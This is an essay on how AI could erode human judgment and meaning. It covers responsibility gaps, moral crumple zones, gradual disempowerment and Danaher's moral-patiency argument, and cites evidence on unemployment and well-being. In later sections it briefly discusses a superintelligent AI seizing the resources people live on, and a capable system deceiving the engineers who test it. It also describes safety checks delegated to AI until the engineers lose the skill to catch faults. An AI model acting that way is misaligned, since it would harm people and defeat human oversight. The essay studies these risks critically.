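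The conservatorship is a better comparison because it shows what can be wrong with well-meant control. Spears could not end it herself and had to persuade a judge. If all of humanity were in her position, there might be no judge to persuade. Delegation is therefore much less worrying when a person can revoke it, but deskilling can take that ability away. Someone who has forgotten how to manage her money may have the legal right to take back control but be afraid to use it.

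In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms make or constrain public decisions. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in the process and understand it, and that algorithms increasingly prevent both. A court can order an agency to publish methods it has kept secret, but publication does not help if the system is too complex for anyone to follow how it reached a result. Parole software could then be right more often than any parole board and still give a prisoner no reasons he could dispute.

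Danaher models the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. Estlund grants that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. Danaher extends the point to accurate machines. He considers both resisting their use and accommodating them, and doubts that either would succeed without sacrificing other things people value in public decision-making.

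Human decisions can also be opaque. A prisoner cannot know what the members of a parole board were thinking, and the reasons they give may not be their real ones. But stated reasons are still useful, because a court can test them and hold the board to the same standard in the next case. An agency that used an opaque system could meet part of Danaher's requirement if it had to give and defend its own reasons, though it would often struggle to show that those reasons had anything to do with the result.

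### Nobody to answer

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias explains how a machine can cause harm for which nobody is fairly responsible. With ordinary machines, responsibility depends on control. The manufacturer specifies how a product will behave, and a person who uses it accordingly takes responsibility for what happens. For example, someone who lights a candle and burns down his house is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

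Machines that learn can escape both kinds of control. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that learn by trial and error how people move around the building. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, costing her company a great deal of money. Nobody in the building told the lifts to do this. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lifts had changed their own settings since they were installed. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but this doesn't let it control any particular wait. It also has to permit some errors, because the lifts learn from them.

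Makers lose control of their machines gradually. A programmer who writes every instruction can find a mistake and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so its makers have to infer its behaviour from tests. If it keeps learning after it is sold, those tests may no longer describe it, and if it operates far from its makers, they may hear about a fault too late to intervene. Many current models don't keep learning once in use, so this part of the argument applies less to them, but their makers still can't read the weights or test every situation. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

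In practice, people usually find somebody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduces its title term for a human operator who is blamed when a system she barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation while the operator absorbs the damage.

Her examples include the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. The two in the cockpit were used to aircraft that mostly flew themselves. When the plane stalled, they should have lowered its nose, but one of them kept raising it. A little over four minutes after the sensors froze, the plane hit the Atlantic and all 228 people died. The official report listed several causes, including poor feedback from the controls, but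 American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors on this model could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

Elish accepts that the pilots made the fatal mistake, but she objects that engineers and regulators had given most of the control to the automation and left all of the responsibility with the crew. American regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, however little of the flying that pilot does. Much the same happened in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's factory-fitted automatic braking did not work while that software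 was driving.

Automated systems do not always produce a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about it. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of unfair blame after a sudden, well-publicised accident. By that reasoning, a benefits officer may be fairly safe, because wrongful refusals come to light slowly, and her applicants are more likely to find nobody to blame than to blame her unfairly.

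A responsibility gap can lead to a moral crumple zone. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, cites Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", in which people want to blame someone for a harm but nobody deserves the blame. A frightened or grieving public may then blame whoever was at the controls.

### When institutions no longer need people

The losses so far have happened in particular offices and cockpits, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something similar could happen to whole societies. They think economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people influence them. Some of this influence is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or choose what to buy. People also influence these institutions without trying, because the institutions cannot function without human work and cooperation.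 In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so firms have had strong reasons to provide what people want.

If AI does the work more cheaply, these reasons weaken. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People see less point in learning skills that machines will soon have, which makes the machines more necessary. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and production shifts towards those who have money. A government funded by taxes on AI companies also needs its citizens less, so it has less reason to educate them or give them a say. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed capable workers and willing soldiers.

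Culture also depends on people. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write and spread most ideas, a harmful one could survive without a healthy human community.

Each change makes the others harder to resist. Voters might want a law to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it. They expect people at first to lose influence while perhaps growing richer. In the extreme case, people would be unable to afford land, energy or food even in a booming economy, and humanity could die out.

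Accountability depends on possible consequences because, as Bovens noted, an actor who faces none is only providing information. Citizens impose consequences on their rulers by voting them out, but also by striking, withholding taxes or refusing to fight. If rulers no longer needed anyone's labour, citizens could still question them but would have much less power to impose consequences.

States with large oil revenues are a partial test, because they too can raise money without taxing their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them. The test is only partial because Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army.

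*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI will continue to progress without interruption while people lose their power. This assumption needs a defence, because mass unemployment or political unrest could disrupt the investment and trade that AI development relies on, and people might react while they still had influence. Kulveit and colleagues answer only part of this objection when they argue that economic pressure would make coordination difficult. The process they describe is plausible, but it is much less certain how far it would go before something stopped it.

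### If machines decide better

One objection is that relying on human judgment leads to avoidable deaths if a machine would have decided better, and Krook himself provides the evidence for it. He cites a comparison of insurance claims covering 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's self-driving cars. The cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Waymo's own researchers helped make the comparison, but even a much smaller difference would matter, because preserving drivers' autonomy also puts other people, such as cyclists, at risk from careless driving.

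Krook replies with a story about a car designed to prevent harm, which refuses to take its owner to his best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. The example shows that a machine can be better at driving safely without having any claim to decide whether a party is worth the risk, so the owner can let the car drive and still decide where to go.

The objection is therefore convincing when people agree on what a good result is and can measure it, but often they do not agree. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), mentions banks, which may care more about avoiding bad loans than about judging applicants correctly. As an invented example, suppose that 900 out of 1,000 applicants would repay a loan, and that a default costs the bank ten times what it earns on a good loan. A strict system lends to only 5 of the bad borrowers but refuses 200 good ones. A lenient system lends to 40 bad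 borrowers and refuses 50 good ones. The strict system makes 205 mistakes and the lenient one 90. But if a good loan earns the bank 1, the strict system's mistakes cost it 5 × 10 + 200 = 250, and the lenient system's cost it 40 × 10 + 50 = 450. The bank will consider the strict system better, but most of the good borrowers refused by that system will not. Someone has to decide whose losses count, and greater accuracy does not settle that.

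Susienka's main argument applies even if the machine reaches the same decisions as human experts. She thinks judges and doctors owe people a human decision when the stakes are high. A judge who sends someone to prison for life should understand what the sentence means for this person and accept the decision as her own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. It is a form of recognition respect, the respect people deserve simply because they are moral agents. An official who reads out a machine's conclusion does not show this respect. Unlike the problem Matthias describes, this failure can occur even when the decision is correct and everyone knows which judge was in charge.

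Susienka limits the claim to relationships that already involve duties of care or justice, such as a doctor's to a patient. Drivers have no such relationship with the strangers they pass, so Susienka can accept self-driving cars and still object to automated sentencing. A benefits officer seems closer to a judge than to a driver, since the officer acts for the state and may decide whether someone can pay the rent.

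Susienka also objects that a statistical system judges people by what usually happens to others like them. "I deserve a judgment about my case," she writes. This objection is less persuasive, because good doctors rely on statistics too. They prescribe a drug because it worked for other patients in a trial. They can also consider whether their patient differs from those patients in some way the trial did not cover, but much of Susienka's objection would not apply to a machine that could do the same.

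Her argument about the people who decide is stronger. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the person in front of her may come to doubt the law, and a jury may refuse to convict. Software might reach the same verdicts, but nobody would have to face the people it punished, so a bad law could last longer. Even someone who doubts that dignity requires human judges has this reason to keep them.

Protecting dignity by requiring a human decision can still mean accepting a less accurate one. A patient with cancer may care far more about a correct diagnosis than about who makes it, and a doctor who ignored a better system would be failing her. Susienka can allow the doctor to use the system's prediction, so long as the doctor takes responsibility for applying it to this patient. But she doubts that a human signature is enough, because people under pressure to work quickly will seldom overrule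 a machine. The legal scholar John Tasioulas has defended a right to a human decision, while Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), concludes that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would be better. Susienka endorses a right to a human decision in at least some cases and wants public debate to settle which ones. That debate would have to consider people who would rather waive the right, such as a defendant who trusts an algorithm more than the local judge. It would also have to consider that a judge who hurries through fifty cases in a morning gives people little recognition too.

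### Whether anyone is really missing

Several philosophers deny that AI creates responsibility gaps. Khomkhunsorn argues that responsibility requires less control than Matthias claims. A drunk driver may have had no control over his car at the moment of the crash, but people blame him because he chose to drink and then drive. Similarly, a company that releases a learning machine can be blameworthy if it knew the risks and took too little care. If it took proper care and the harm was beyond anyone's control, the company is like an attentive driver who hits a pedestrian who has run into the road. The harm is a tragedy, but no blame is missing because nobody did anything wrong.

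Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), adds that responsibility takes several forms. People can demand an explanation or an improvement even where blame would be out of place. Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to specify when they occur and why they would be bad. If they worry that companies will become careless or that victims will go uncompensated, the law can address both problems by making companies pay for harm whether or not they were at fault.

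These objections refute the claim that machines often cause harm that calls for blame when nobody deserves it. They are less reassuring for the applicant who was in hospital. In principle he may have several people to blame, including the officer, her manager, the software company and the minister, but each of them can point to another. Khomkhunsorn accepts that there is a problem of this sort. He thinks the more serious gap opens when people who build or use AI do not regard its results as their own, and so feel no duty to explain them. Relying heavily on a machine can make a person feel detached from the effects of her work.

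One of Matthias's own examples shows why blame and accountability need separate treatment. He describes a system that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples, for use in places with no experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss as few cancers as possible and accepted more false alarms as a result. Matthias concludes that the programmer of such a system is not responsible for a false alarm if everybody knew the system's limits. Perhaps nobody is to blame, but the person who chose how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found can still explain that choice to a patient who spent weeks afraid because of one.

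Matthias's later remarks also concern power more than philosophy. According to The Irish Times (2023), he thinks closing the gap means confronting companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. If he is right, the philosophers who say designers remain answerable have shown only that designers ought to answer for what their systems do.

### Whether some gaps are welcome

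Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) defends some responsibility gaps. In a tragic choice, every option violates a serious moral claim. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who will die without it must fail someone she owes care. She may feel guilty for years, and the dead patient's family may never forgive her. Danaher thinks people cope with such choices by pretending they are not tragic, passing them to somebody else, or facing them. Passing a choice to another person only moves the burden, but a machine would not suffer under it. So he thinks people should sometimes welcome the resulting responsibility gap, although he does not think they should hand over every painful decision.

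However, a machine that allocates ventilators needs criteria, such as age or the chance of survival. Whoever sets them has made part of the tragic choice in advance, probably far from the patients. Susienka would also say that such a decision ought to trouble the person who makes it. That distress can be useful, since a doctor who has had to choose between patients twice in a week is likely to demand more ventilators.

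Danaher's argument nevertheless gives a good reason to spare doctors some of the blame and guilt, but much less reason to excuse a hospital from explaining itself. Although a lottery would protect the doctor in the same way as a machine, the family of a patient who lost could still ask why the hospital had held one, and someone there would have to answer.

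## Views that reject the choice

Danaher would spare a doctor some tragic choices, but in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019) he warns that people could stop acting as responsible agents at work, in public life and at home. If he is right, loss of meaning and loss of judgment both belong to a single loss of agency, so it makes little sense to ask which is the greater danger. Tasioulas, who defends a right to a human decision, similarly treats participation as central to both well-being and morality.

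Other writers reject the choice because they think the greatest danger is that a few people will use AI to seize power, that someone will misuse it, or that nobody will be able to control it.

### The crisis of moral patiency

A moral agent can understand moral reasons, act on them and take responsibility for what she does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong or benefit. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent, and most adults are both. Danaher thinks people can display agency and patiency to different degrees, though philosophers usually treat them as statuses that one either has or lacks. He compares agency to a muscle that weakens without exercise. A student who examines an argument for giving to charity, accepts it and plans her life around it is using her agency fully. Someone seriously ill may, for a time, mostly receive what others provide.

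His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anything that suppresses people's moral agency threatens some of the foundational values of their civilization.
2. There is good reason to think that trends in robotics and AI will suppress it.
3. So there is good reason to think that these trends threaten those values.

Danaher gives three reasons for premise 1. Since the ancient Greeks, many philosophers have held that a good life consists in developing virtues such as courage and honesty, which requires acting. Liberal states restrict coercion because they presume that citizens can run their own lives. Much moral progress has come from recognising the agency of people who had been denied it, such as slaves and women.

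The point about liberal states is weaker than it looks. A citizen who has not voted for thirty years still has the right to vote, and Danaher accepts that people would remain moral agents no matter how rarely they acted as such. He claims only that their rights would come to seem less important. That would still be dangerous, since a government can more easily abolish a right that hardly anyone uses.

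Danaher begins his argument for premise 2 with driving. Cars used to extend people's agency by taking them further than they could walk. Cruise control and automatic braking then took over some of the driver's work, and a fully self-driving car would take over the rest. This alone would not trouble him, because someone who no longer has to drive can use her agency elsewhere, perhaps to better effect. He expects a crisis only if machines close all the major outlets for agency, and he thinks they could do so in work, government and personal life.

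At work, people provide for others, develop virtues and often find meaning. A basic income would replace their wages, but they would be receiving a benefit instead of earning an income by producing something. In government, an official who refuses someone welfare because an algorithm flagged possible fraud, without understanding why or being able to question it, does little more than approve the algorithm's output. In personal life, algorithms already suggest whom to date, and fitness devices nudge people to exercise. As these tools improve, people may do less of the thinking and persevering that develops their character.

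Treating both losses as one is attractive because the same process can take meaning from a worker and judgment from an official, and it does not require a malicious or superintelligent machine. Danaher illustrates this with the film *Wall-E*, in which helpful robots fly a spaceship and feed its passengers, who lie in motorised chairs and watch screens.

### Chan's reply

In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, the philosopher Berman Chan argues that Danaher relies on two undefended assumptions, one of which is that AI will be friendly. Chan draws on an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom that a superintelligent machine with almost any goal, even solving a mathematics problem, would try to acquire the resources people live on. Such a machine would be more likely to destroy people than to take their jobs and pay them an income. People who fought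 back would be exercising their agency, and if they lost, passivity would no longer be the problem.

The other assumption is that most people will let AI assistants run their personal lives. Chan doubts this because many readers of Nozick's thought experiment say they would refuse to enter the experience machine. They want to live their own lives and be a certain kind of person. The same reasons might lead them to reject an assistant that made nearly all their decisions.

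Both objections concern premise 2. The objection about friendliness barely applies to systems already in use. Software that flags benefit claims doesn't compete with anyone for resources, but it can still lead officials to accept its results without using their own judgment. The objection matters more to Danaher's prediction of mass unemployment, at least if mass unemployment would require far more capable machines.

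Chan's argument is stronger when it concerns personal life, although the experience machine is an imperfect comparison because Nozick asks people to make one drastic decision with full knowledge of what it involves, whereas people come to rely on an assistant gradually. A woman might let it choose her route, then a restaurant, then the wording of an apology to her sister, without ever deciding to give up control of her life. Chan accepts that people who intend to resist may give in, but replies that Danaher has to show that most of them will. This reply is fair because Danaher offers examples of the temptation but no evidence of how many people give in to it.

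This gap matters because Danaher says that people who lose agency in one part of life can recover it in another. If most people kept control of their personal lives, the losses at work and in government could be serious without amounting to the general crisis he predicts. His later proposal of a virtual utopia depends on the same possibility, because people have to play a game themselves to become good at it.

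Chan's reply does little to answer the argument about government, because an applicant may be unable to opt out of an algorithm that a benefits agency has chosen, however much willpower they have. Danaher also hopes that people will steer the technology differently, but he notes that competition, the demand for efficiency and ordinary psychological biases work against this.

### Vallor on "superhuman" AI

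Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh and a former AI ethicist at Google, worries that people will stop believing in their agency, whereas Danaher worries that they will stop using it. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she attacks the habit of calling AI "superhuman".

Vallor thinks "superhuman" means human to a greater degree. Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, but more intensely, and not merely because he can fly. An aeroplane is faster than any runner, but nobody calls it superhuman. So people who call an AI system superhuman because it beats humans at a vast range of tasks assume that being human is a matter of completing tasks. Anyone who accepts this may come to see themselves and others as slow, unreliable machines, to be replaced when better ones arrive. Vallor thinks industrialists have encouraged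 this view of workers for centuries, and that labour and human rights movements resisted it by insisting on dignity and justice.

Vallor told Nautilus that when she gives talks explaining that AI systems are not minds, someone in the audience tends to come up afterwards and say that people aren't really rational or responsible either, because they also just match patterns. People who believed that would have less reason to value their own decisions or to object when somebody took them away. Vallor therefore sees a connection between the threat to the significance of human life and authoritarian claims that people are unfit to govern themselves. In her book *The AI Mirror*, quoted by the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she calls the danger an erosion of people's "moral and political confidence in ourselves and one another".

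A few conversations after lectures are weak evidence that talk of superhuman AI is changing how people see themselves. Chess players also use "superhuman" more narrowly, for computer play that no person could match, and they have not concluded that people are merely inferior chess machines. Vallor herself gives a reason for hope, taken from the philosopher Albert Borgmann. After microwave ovens became common, many people rediscovered cooking as a craft and a way of spending time together. AI might likewise remind people what they value in their own thinking.

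Her claim that AI systems do not think is controversial. Nautilus mentions that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, believes language models understand language much as people do. But her conclusion about self-government does not depend on who is right, because Estlund's point about rule by the knowledgeable would apply even to a machine that did think.

### Catholic teaching on work and responsibility

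The Catholic Church also connects meaning with judgment, but it starts from an account of human dignity. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), issued by two Vatican departments, calls work "part of the meaning of life on this earth". From this, it concludes that technological progress should not aim to replace more and more human work, and that AI should assist rather than replace human judgment.

They also hold that only human beings are moral agents, so it must be possible to identify who is responsible when people use AI. People who rely on a system's results remain responsible for the power they have delegated to it, and someone should be accountable at every stage of a decision. Doctors, however, should never delegate decisions about treatment to AI. The departments add that current uses of AI can deskill workers, subject them to automated surveillance and confine them to repetitive tasks, weakening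 their sense of agency.

Although the Vatican values work highly, it does not regard people who cannot work as worth less. It holds that people have dignity because they are created in the image of God, and it includes an unborn child, an unconscious person and an old person who is suffering. A worker who loses her job to a machine therefore loses something valuable, but she keeps her full dignity. People who do not share the theology can reach a similar conclusion from human rights, which the Vatican describes as common ground.

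Pope Leo XIV has since written an encyclical, a formal teaching letter, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers. The date suggests that Leo XIV connects AI with the older question of how industrial societies treat labour.

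*Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, makes the connection with agency more explicit. Its scholars worked at the Vatican's invitation, but it is not official teaching. It treats manipulation, deskilling and government by algorithm as threats to human agency. In the preface, Bishop Paul Tighe distinguishes between freedom from interference and freedom to pursue the good. Someone with no boss and no commitments has the first kind, but Tighe thinks the second also requires a supportive community and a purpose that makes it worthwhile to act.

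### A monk, a child and a bored official

If loss of meaning and loss of judgment are the same loss, it should be hard to find someone who finds plenty of meaning in life but has little authority to make decisions, or the reverse.

A monk who has taken a vow of obedience may have a deeply meaningful life, even though his abbot decides what work he does and the monastery's rule settles when he eats, sleeps and prays. Danaher could answer that the monk has given up authority but not agency, since he chose the vow, has to keep choosing to honour it, and makes a considerable effort to pray attentively at four in the morning. This answer is convincing, but it also shows that people can give up a great deal of decision-making without losing meaning, provided that they do so for a purpose they accept. A benefits officer whose employer installs new software has not chosen to give up decisions for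 such a purpose.

Small children are a harder case for the view that meaning consists of agency. Danaher himself gives early childhood as an example of a largely passive stage of life. Yet a three-year-old's life doesn't seem meaningless when she is absorbed in building a tower with her grandfather, even though he chose the blocks and decided when they would play. Perhaps her life has meaning partly because she is becoming an agent. That would explain why we would pity an adult who lived permanently as she does. But if she were going to die at four, it would be cruel to conclude that her life could have no meaning. People who think being loved can give a life some meaning have a simpler explanation. Agency may matter more to an adult's life than to a child's, but meaning cannot consist of agency alone.

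Suppose an official who decides planning appeals has time to study each one and can overrule the software, and a court can make her explain her decisions. She decides well, but she no longer cares whether anyone builds anything, and each evening she feels that the day was empty. Human judgment has not been lost here, and her applicants have nothing to complain about. On Wolf's account, though, the work gives her life no meaning because she does not love it.

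A defender of the single-loss view could say that the official also lacks agency, because she pursues her employer's aims rather than her own. But if every loss of meaning counts as a loss of agency, the view becomes true by definition and is no longer a claim about what AI will do. Treating the two losses as one also makes it easy to miss that they need different remedies.

More plausibly, the two losses often share a cause. When software takes over the decisions in a job that somebody cares about, it can remove both the judgment and much of the meaning. That is a good reason to look for changes that protect both, such as leaving staff enough time to investigate difficult cases, although protecting one may not always protect the other.

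### Danger from power, misuse and loss of control

Another objection is that both worries assume people will survive and have their needs met, and nobody has secured either. If nobody provides for people whose work is no longer needed, their problem is hunger rather than having nothing useful to do. Bostrom makes these assumptions openly in his thought experiment about a solved world. In reality, the people who own the machines may keep the gains, someone may use AI to attack others, or the machines may escape everyone's control. Any of these could take away meaning and judgment along with much else.

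Concentrated power is another danger. The Vatican warns that replacing workers with AI could enrich a few people by impoverishing many. If the owners of the machines refused to share their wealth, an unemployed accountant would worry more about paying rent than about how to spend her free time. Even if they shared it, she would depend on them to keep doing so.

Deliberate misuse of AI may leave human judgment fully intact. A dictator who uses AI to find dissidents has weighed his reasons and decided what to do, and everyone may know he gave the order. The danger is that his aim is terrible and nobody can stop him. Involving more people in the search would not help if they shared his aims. Accountability would help, because it includes consequences, but a dictator's power consists largely in escaping them.

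Chan accuses Danaher of overlooking the danger of losing control of AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns that people may lose control of superhuman AI within a few years. Vallor, who argued with him about the word "superhuman" at a conference in 2023, objects to his language but agrees that it is dangerous to put powerful, unpredictable systems into critical infrastructure and defence. Such a system could shut down a power grid without being conscious or superhuman in her sense.

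There is a strong case for treating human extinction and permanent dictatorship as the most severe dangers. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to find life meaningful or to decide anything, and no later generation could repair the mistake. A permanent dictatorship might be almost as hard to reverse. But avoiding catastrophe would not by itself give people a good life.

Chan's point about resistance implies that people fighting hostile machines for their survival might have more purpose than the comfortable citizens of a safe society, because they would have urgent aims and real responsibility. They would still be far worse off. Anyone who ranks dangers only by how much meaning they remove will therefore badly misjudge some of them.

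The charge of assuming a safe outcome applies to worries about Bostrom's deep redundancy, which cannot arise unless AI goes extraordinarily well. It applies much less to worries about the loss of judgment. Robodebt harmed Australian welfare recipients without any superintelligence, and a benefits officer can stop reading her files whether or not anyone has worked out how to control future AI.

### How eroded judgment could lead to the other dangers

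People who worry about the loss of judgment can also reply that it makes the other dangers more likely. The Vatican makes part of this case, arguing that responsibility becomes unclear because no individual can oversee all the data an AI system uses, and that powerful companies could exploit this to manipulate public opinion or serve their own interests.

A would-be dictator benefits in a different way, because he has always needed officials to carry out his orders, and some may refuse, delay or warn the people targeted. Software that carries out the same orders has no conscience to appeal to. If the remaining officials have spent years approving whatever appears on their screens, they may not notice when a routine fraud check becomes a search for the government's critics. Citizens who accept the story Vallor describes, that people are too irrational to govern themselves, may not object either.

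The route to losing control of AI is similar. Suppose a company relies on one AI system to check whether another is safe. At first its engineers repeat some of the tests themselves, but the results always agree, so they begin to read only the summary. A few years later, the checking system misses a dangerous fault, and nobody at the company has enough practice to find it. Nobody wanted to give up control, and the engineers still have the formal authority to stop the release. Kulveit and colleagues fear that whole societies could lose influence through steps like these.

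This reply gives people whose main fear is catastrophe a reason to care about eroded judgment, but it doesn't show that eroded judgment is the root of every catastrophic danger. A small group with excellent judgment could use AI to plan a coup, and a terrorist could misuse it without anyone having become careless. A sufficiently capable system might also deceive engineers who read every file and repeat every test. Preventing those outcomes would also require other measures, such as restricting access to dangerous capabilities and finding better ways to control AI systems.

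## Whether meaning depends on being needed

People who fear a loss of meaning assume that it matters to us whether anyone needs what we do. But someone who loses a job usually also loses wages, standing, a reason to get up and the company of colleagues. If a benefits officer felt that her life meant less after software replaced her, any of these losses might explain it. A government could replace her income, and a college or a choir could give her company and a timetable, but there is no substitute for actually being needed. The argument about meaning is therefore much stronger if no longer being needed does harm by itself.

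### People without jobs

The classic study comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, closed during the Great Depression. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village in the early 1930s, when most families had no one working. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books, although the library had stopped charging for loans. The men walked slowly, often stopped in the street and could barely say how they had spent the day. The women were busier because they still had households to run on very little money. Even so, one of them said that returning to the factory would make her happier than anything, and not only for the money: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls ...".

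Marienthal shows that free time alone does not give people a leisure culture. The villagers became poor, idle and unneeded at the same time, so the study can't show which of these changes harmed them.

Jahoda later proposed that a job provides five things besides pay: a daily structure, contact with people outside the family, status, regular activity and "collective purpose", the sense of being useful to others. Paul, Scholl and colleagues tested her theory in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (2023) by combining 106 studies, mostly from Australia, Europe and North America. They measured the gap between two groups as *d*, the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.45 means that the average employed person scores higher than about two thirds of unemployed people, and a *d* of 0.94 means higher than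 about five sixths.

| | Employed people's lead over unemployed people (*d*) | Employed people's lead over retired people (*d*) | Independent link with mental health (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Financial situation | 0.73 | – | 0.20 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | – | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

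A dash means that Paul and colleagues report no significant gap. The last column estimates how strongly each item is linked to mental health among people who are alike on the other five. People who feel useful to others tend to have better mental health than people with the same money, routine and status who do not feel useful. Only money has a stronger link. This somewhat supports the view that being needed matters in its own right. But depression also makes people feel useless, which may account for part of the link, and all six items together explain only 19 per cent of the differences in mental health.

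The unemployed fall furthest behind in status, which has more to do with how other people regard them than with whether anyone needs their work. People can also find some of Jahoda's five kinds of experience outside a job. *Which theory is best?*, a review of theories about unemployment and health, describes Ian Miles's finding that the well-being of unemployed men in Brighton was closely connected with how much access they had to these experiences.

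Mental health is different from meaning, however, and few of these studies measure meaning directly. In the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of about 203,000 people in 22 countries, respondents rate their agreement with the statement "I understand my purpose in life" from 0 to 10. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses* (Padgett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) reports first-wave averages of 7.08 for unemployed people looking for a job, 7.67 for employees, and 7.68 for homemakers, who are unpaid but whose families usually need them. The unemployed were further behind employees on life satisfaction, at 5.97 against 6.89, according to *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*.

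So unemployed people differ from employees more in how satisfied they are than in how clearly they see a purpose. That fits Frey's distinction between happiness and meaning, although he expected meaning to be harder to protect. But the survey question may miss part of the loss. A nurse who can't find a job may understand her purpose and be miserable because she can't pursue it. Data from a single point in time also can't show whether unemployment weakened anyone's sense of purpose, because people who lack direction may find it harder to get or keep a job.

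### Cash and work in experiments

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that separated work from income among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal jobs. One group worked about three days a week for two months. On each working day they walked through their part of the camp four times and counted what their neighbours were doing, which took around two and a half hours. A second group received the same pay just for answering a weekly survey, and a third answered the survey for only a small fee.

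The workers' well-being rose by 0.21 units on an index that included depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. After the two months, 69 per cent of the workers were willing to work another week unpaid, and about three quarters of those would have turned down an easier activity that paid 200 taka (roughly $2.50) to do so.

The reasons are harder to establish, because the researchers did not vary them separately. They found little sign that the company of others or the job's usefulness to the community explained the benefit, and the workers otherwise spent their days much as the cash group did. But the workers came to feel more valuable to their families. Since both groups brought home the same amount, earning the money seems to have mattered to them. In a 2021 version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues reported that the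 benefits were concentrated among men, perhaps because men in a socially conservative community feel more pressure to provide.

Income clearly didn't account for all of the benefit, so a basic income might leave many people worse off than a job would. But the job existed only because researchers had created it, and it still did people good. If two and a half hours of counting neighbours can make a man feel valuable to his family, a rich society might provide something similar after machines have taken over the necessary work. However, the refugees had no reason to think that nobody wanted their counts, and it is much less clear that people would benefit from a job they knew to be pointless.

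Other experiments have found that money by itself can help. *Cash-like vouchers improve psychological well-being of vulnerable and displaced persons* (Quattrochi, Bisimwa and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 976 households in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, in which those that received vouchers had better psychological well-being. In Kenya, Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro randomly assigned villages and households to receive nothing, $400 or $1,500. *Does poverty alleviation decrease depression symptoms in post-conflict settings?* summarises their results: the money reduced distress and depression, and the people who received most also had lower levels of a stress hormone. These families were poor and most still had work to do, so the trials show the benefits of relieving hardship but not whether comfort can replace work.

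An American trial comes a little closer to the conditions people imagine under a basic income. From 2020, the research organisation OpenResearch paid 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and compared them with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The first group worked just over an hour less a week on average and spent more time on leisure. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second. These results give no sign that unearned money harms people and little sign that it makes them happier in the long term. However, nearly all the recipients knew that the payments would end, and most kept working.

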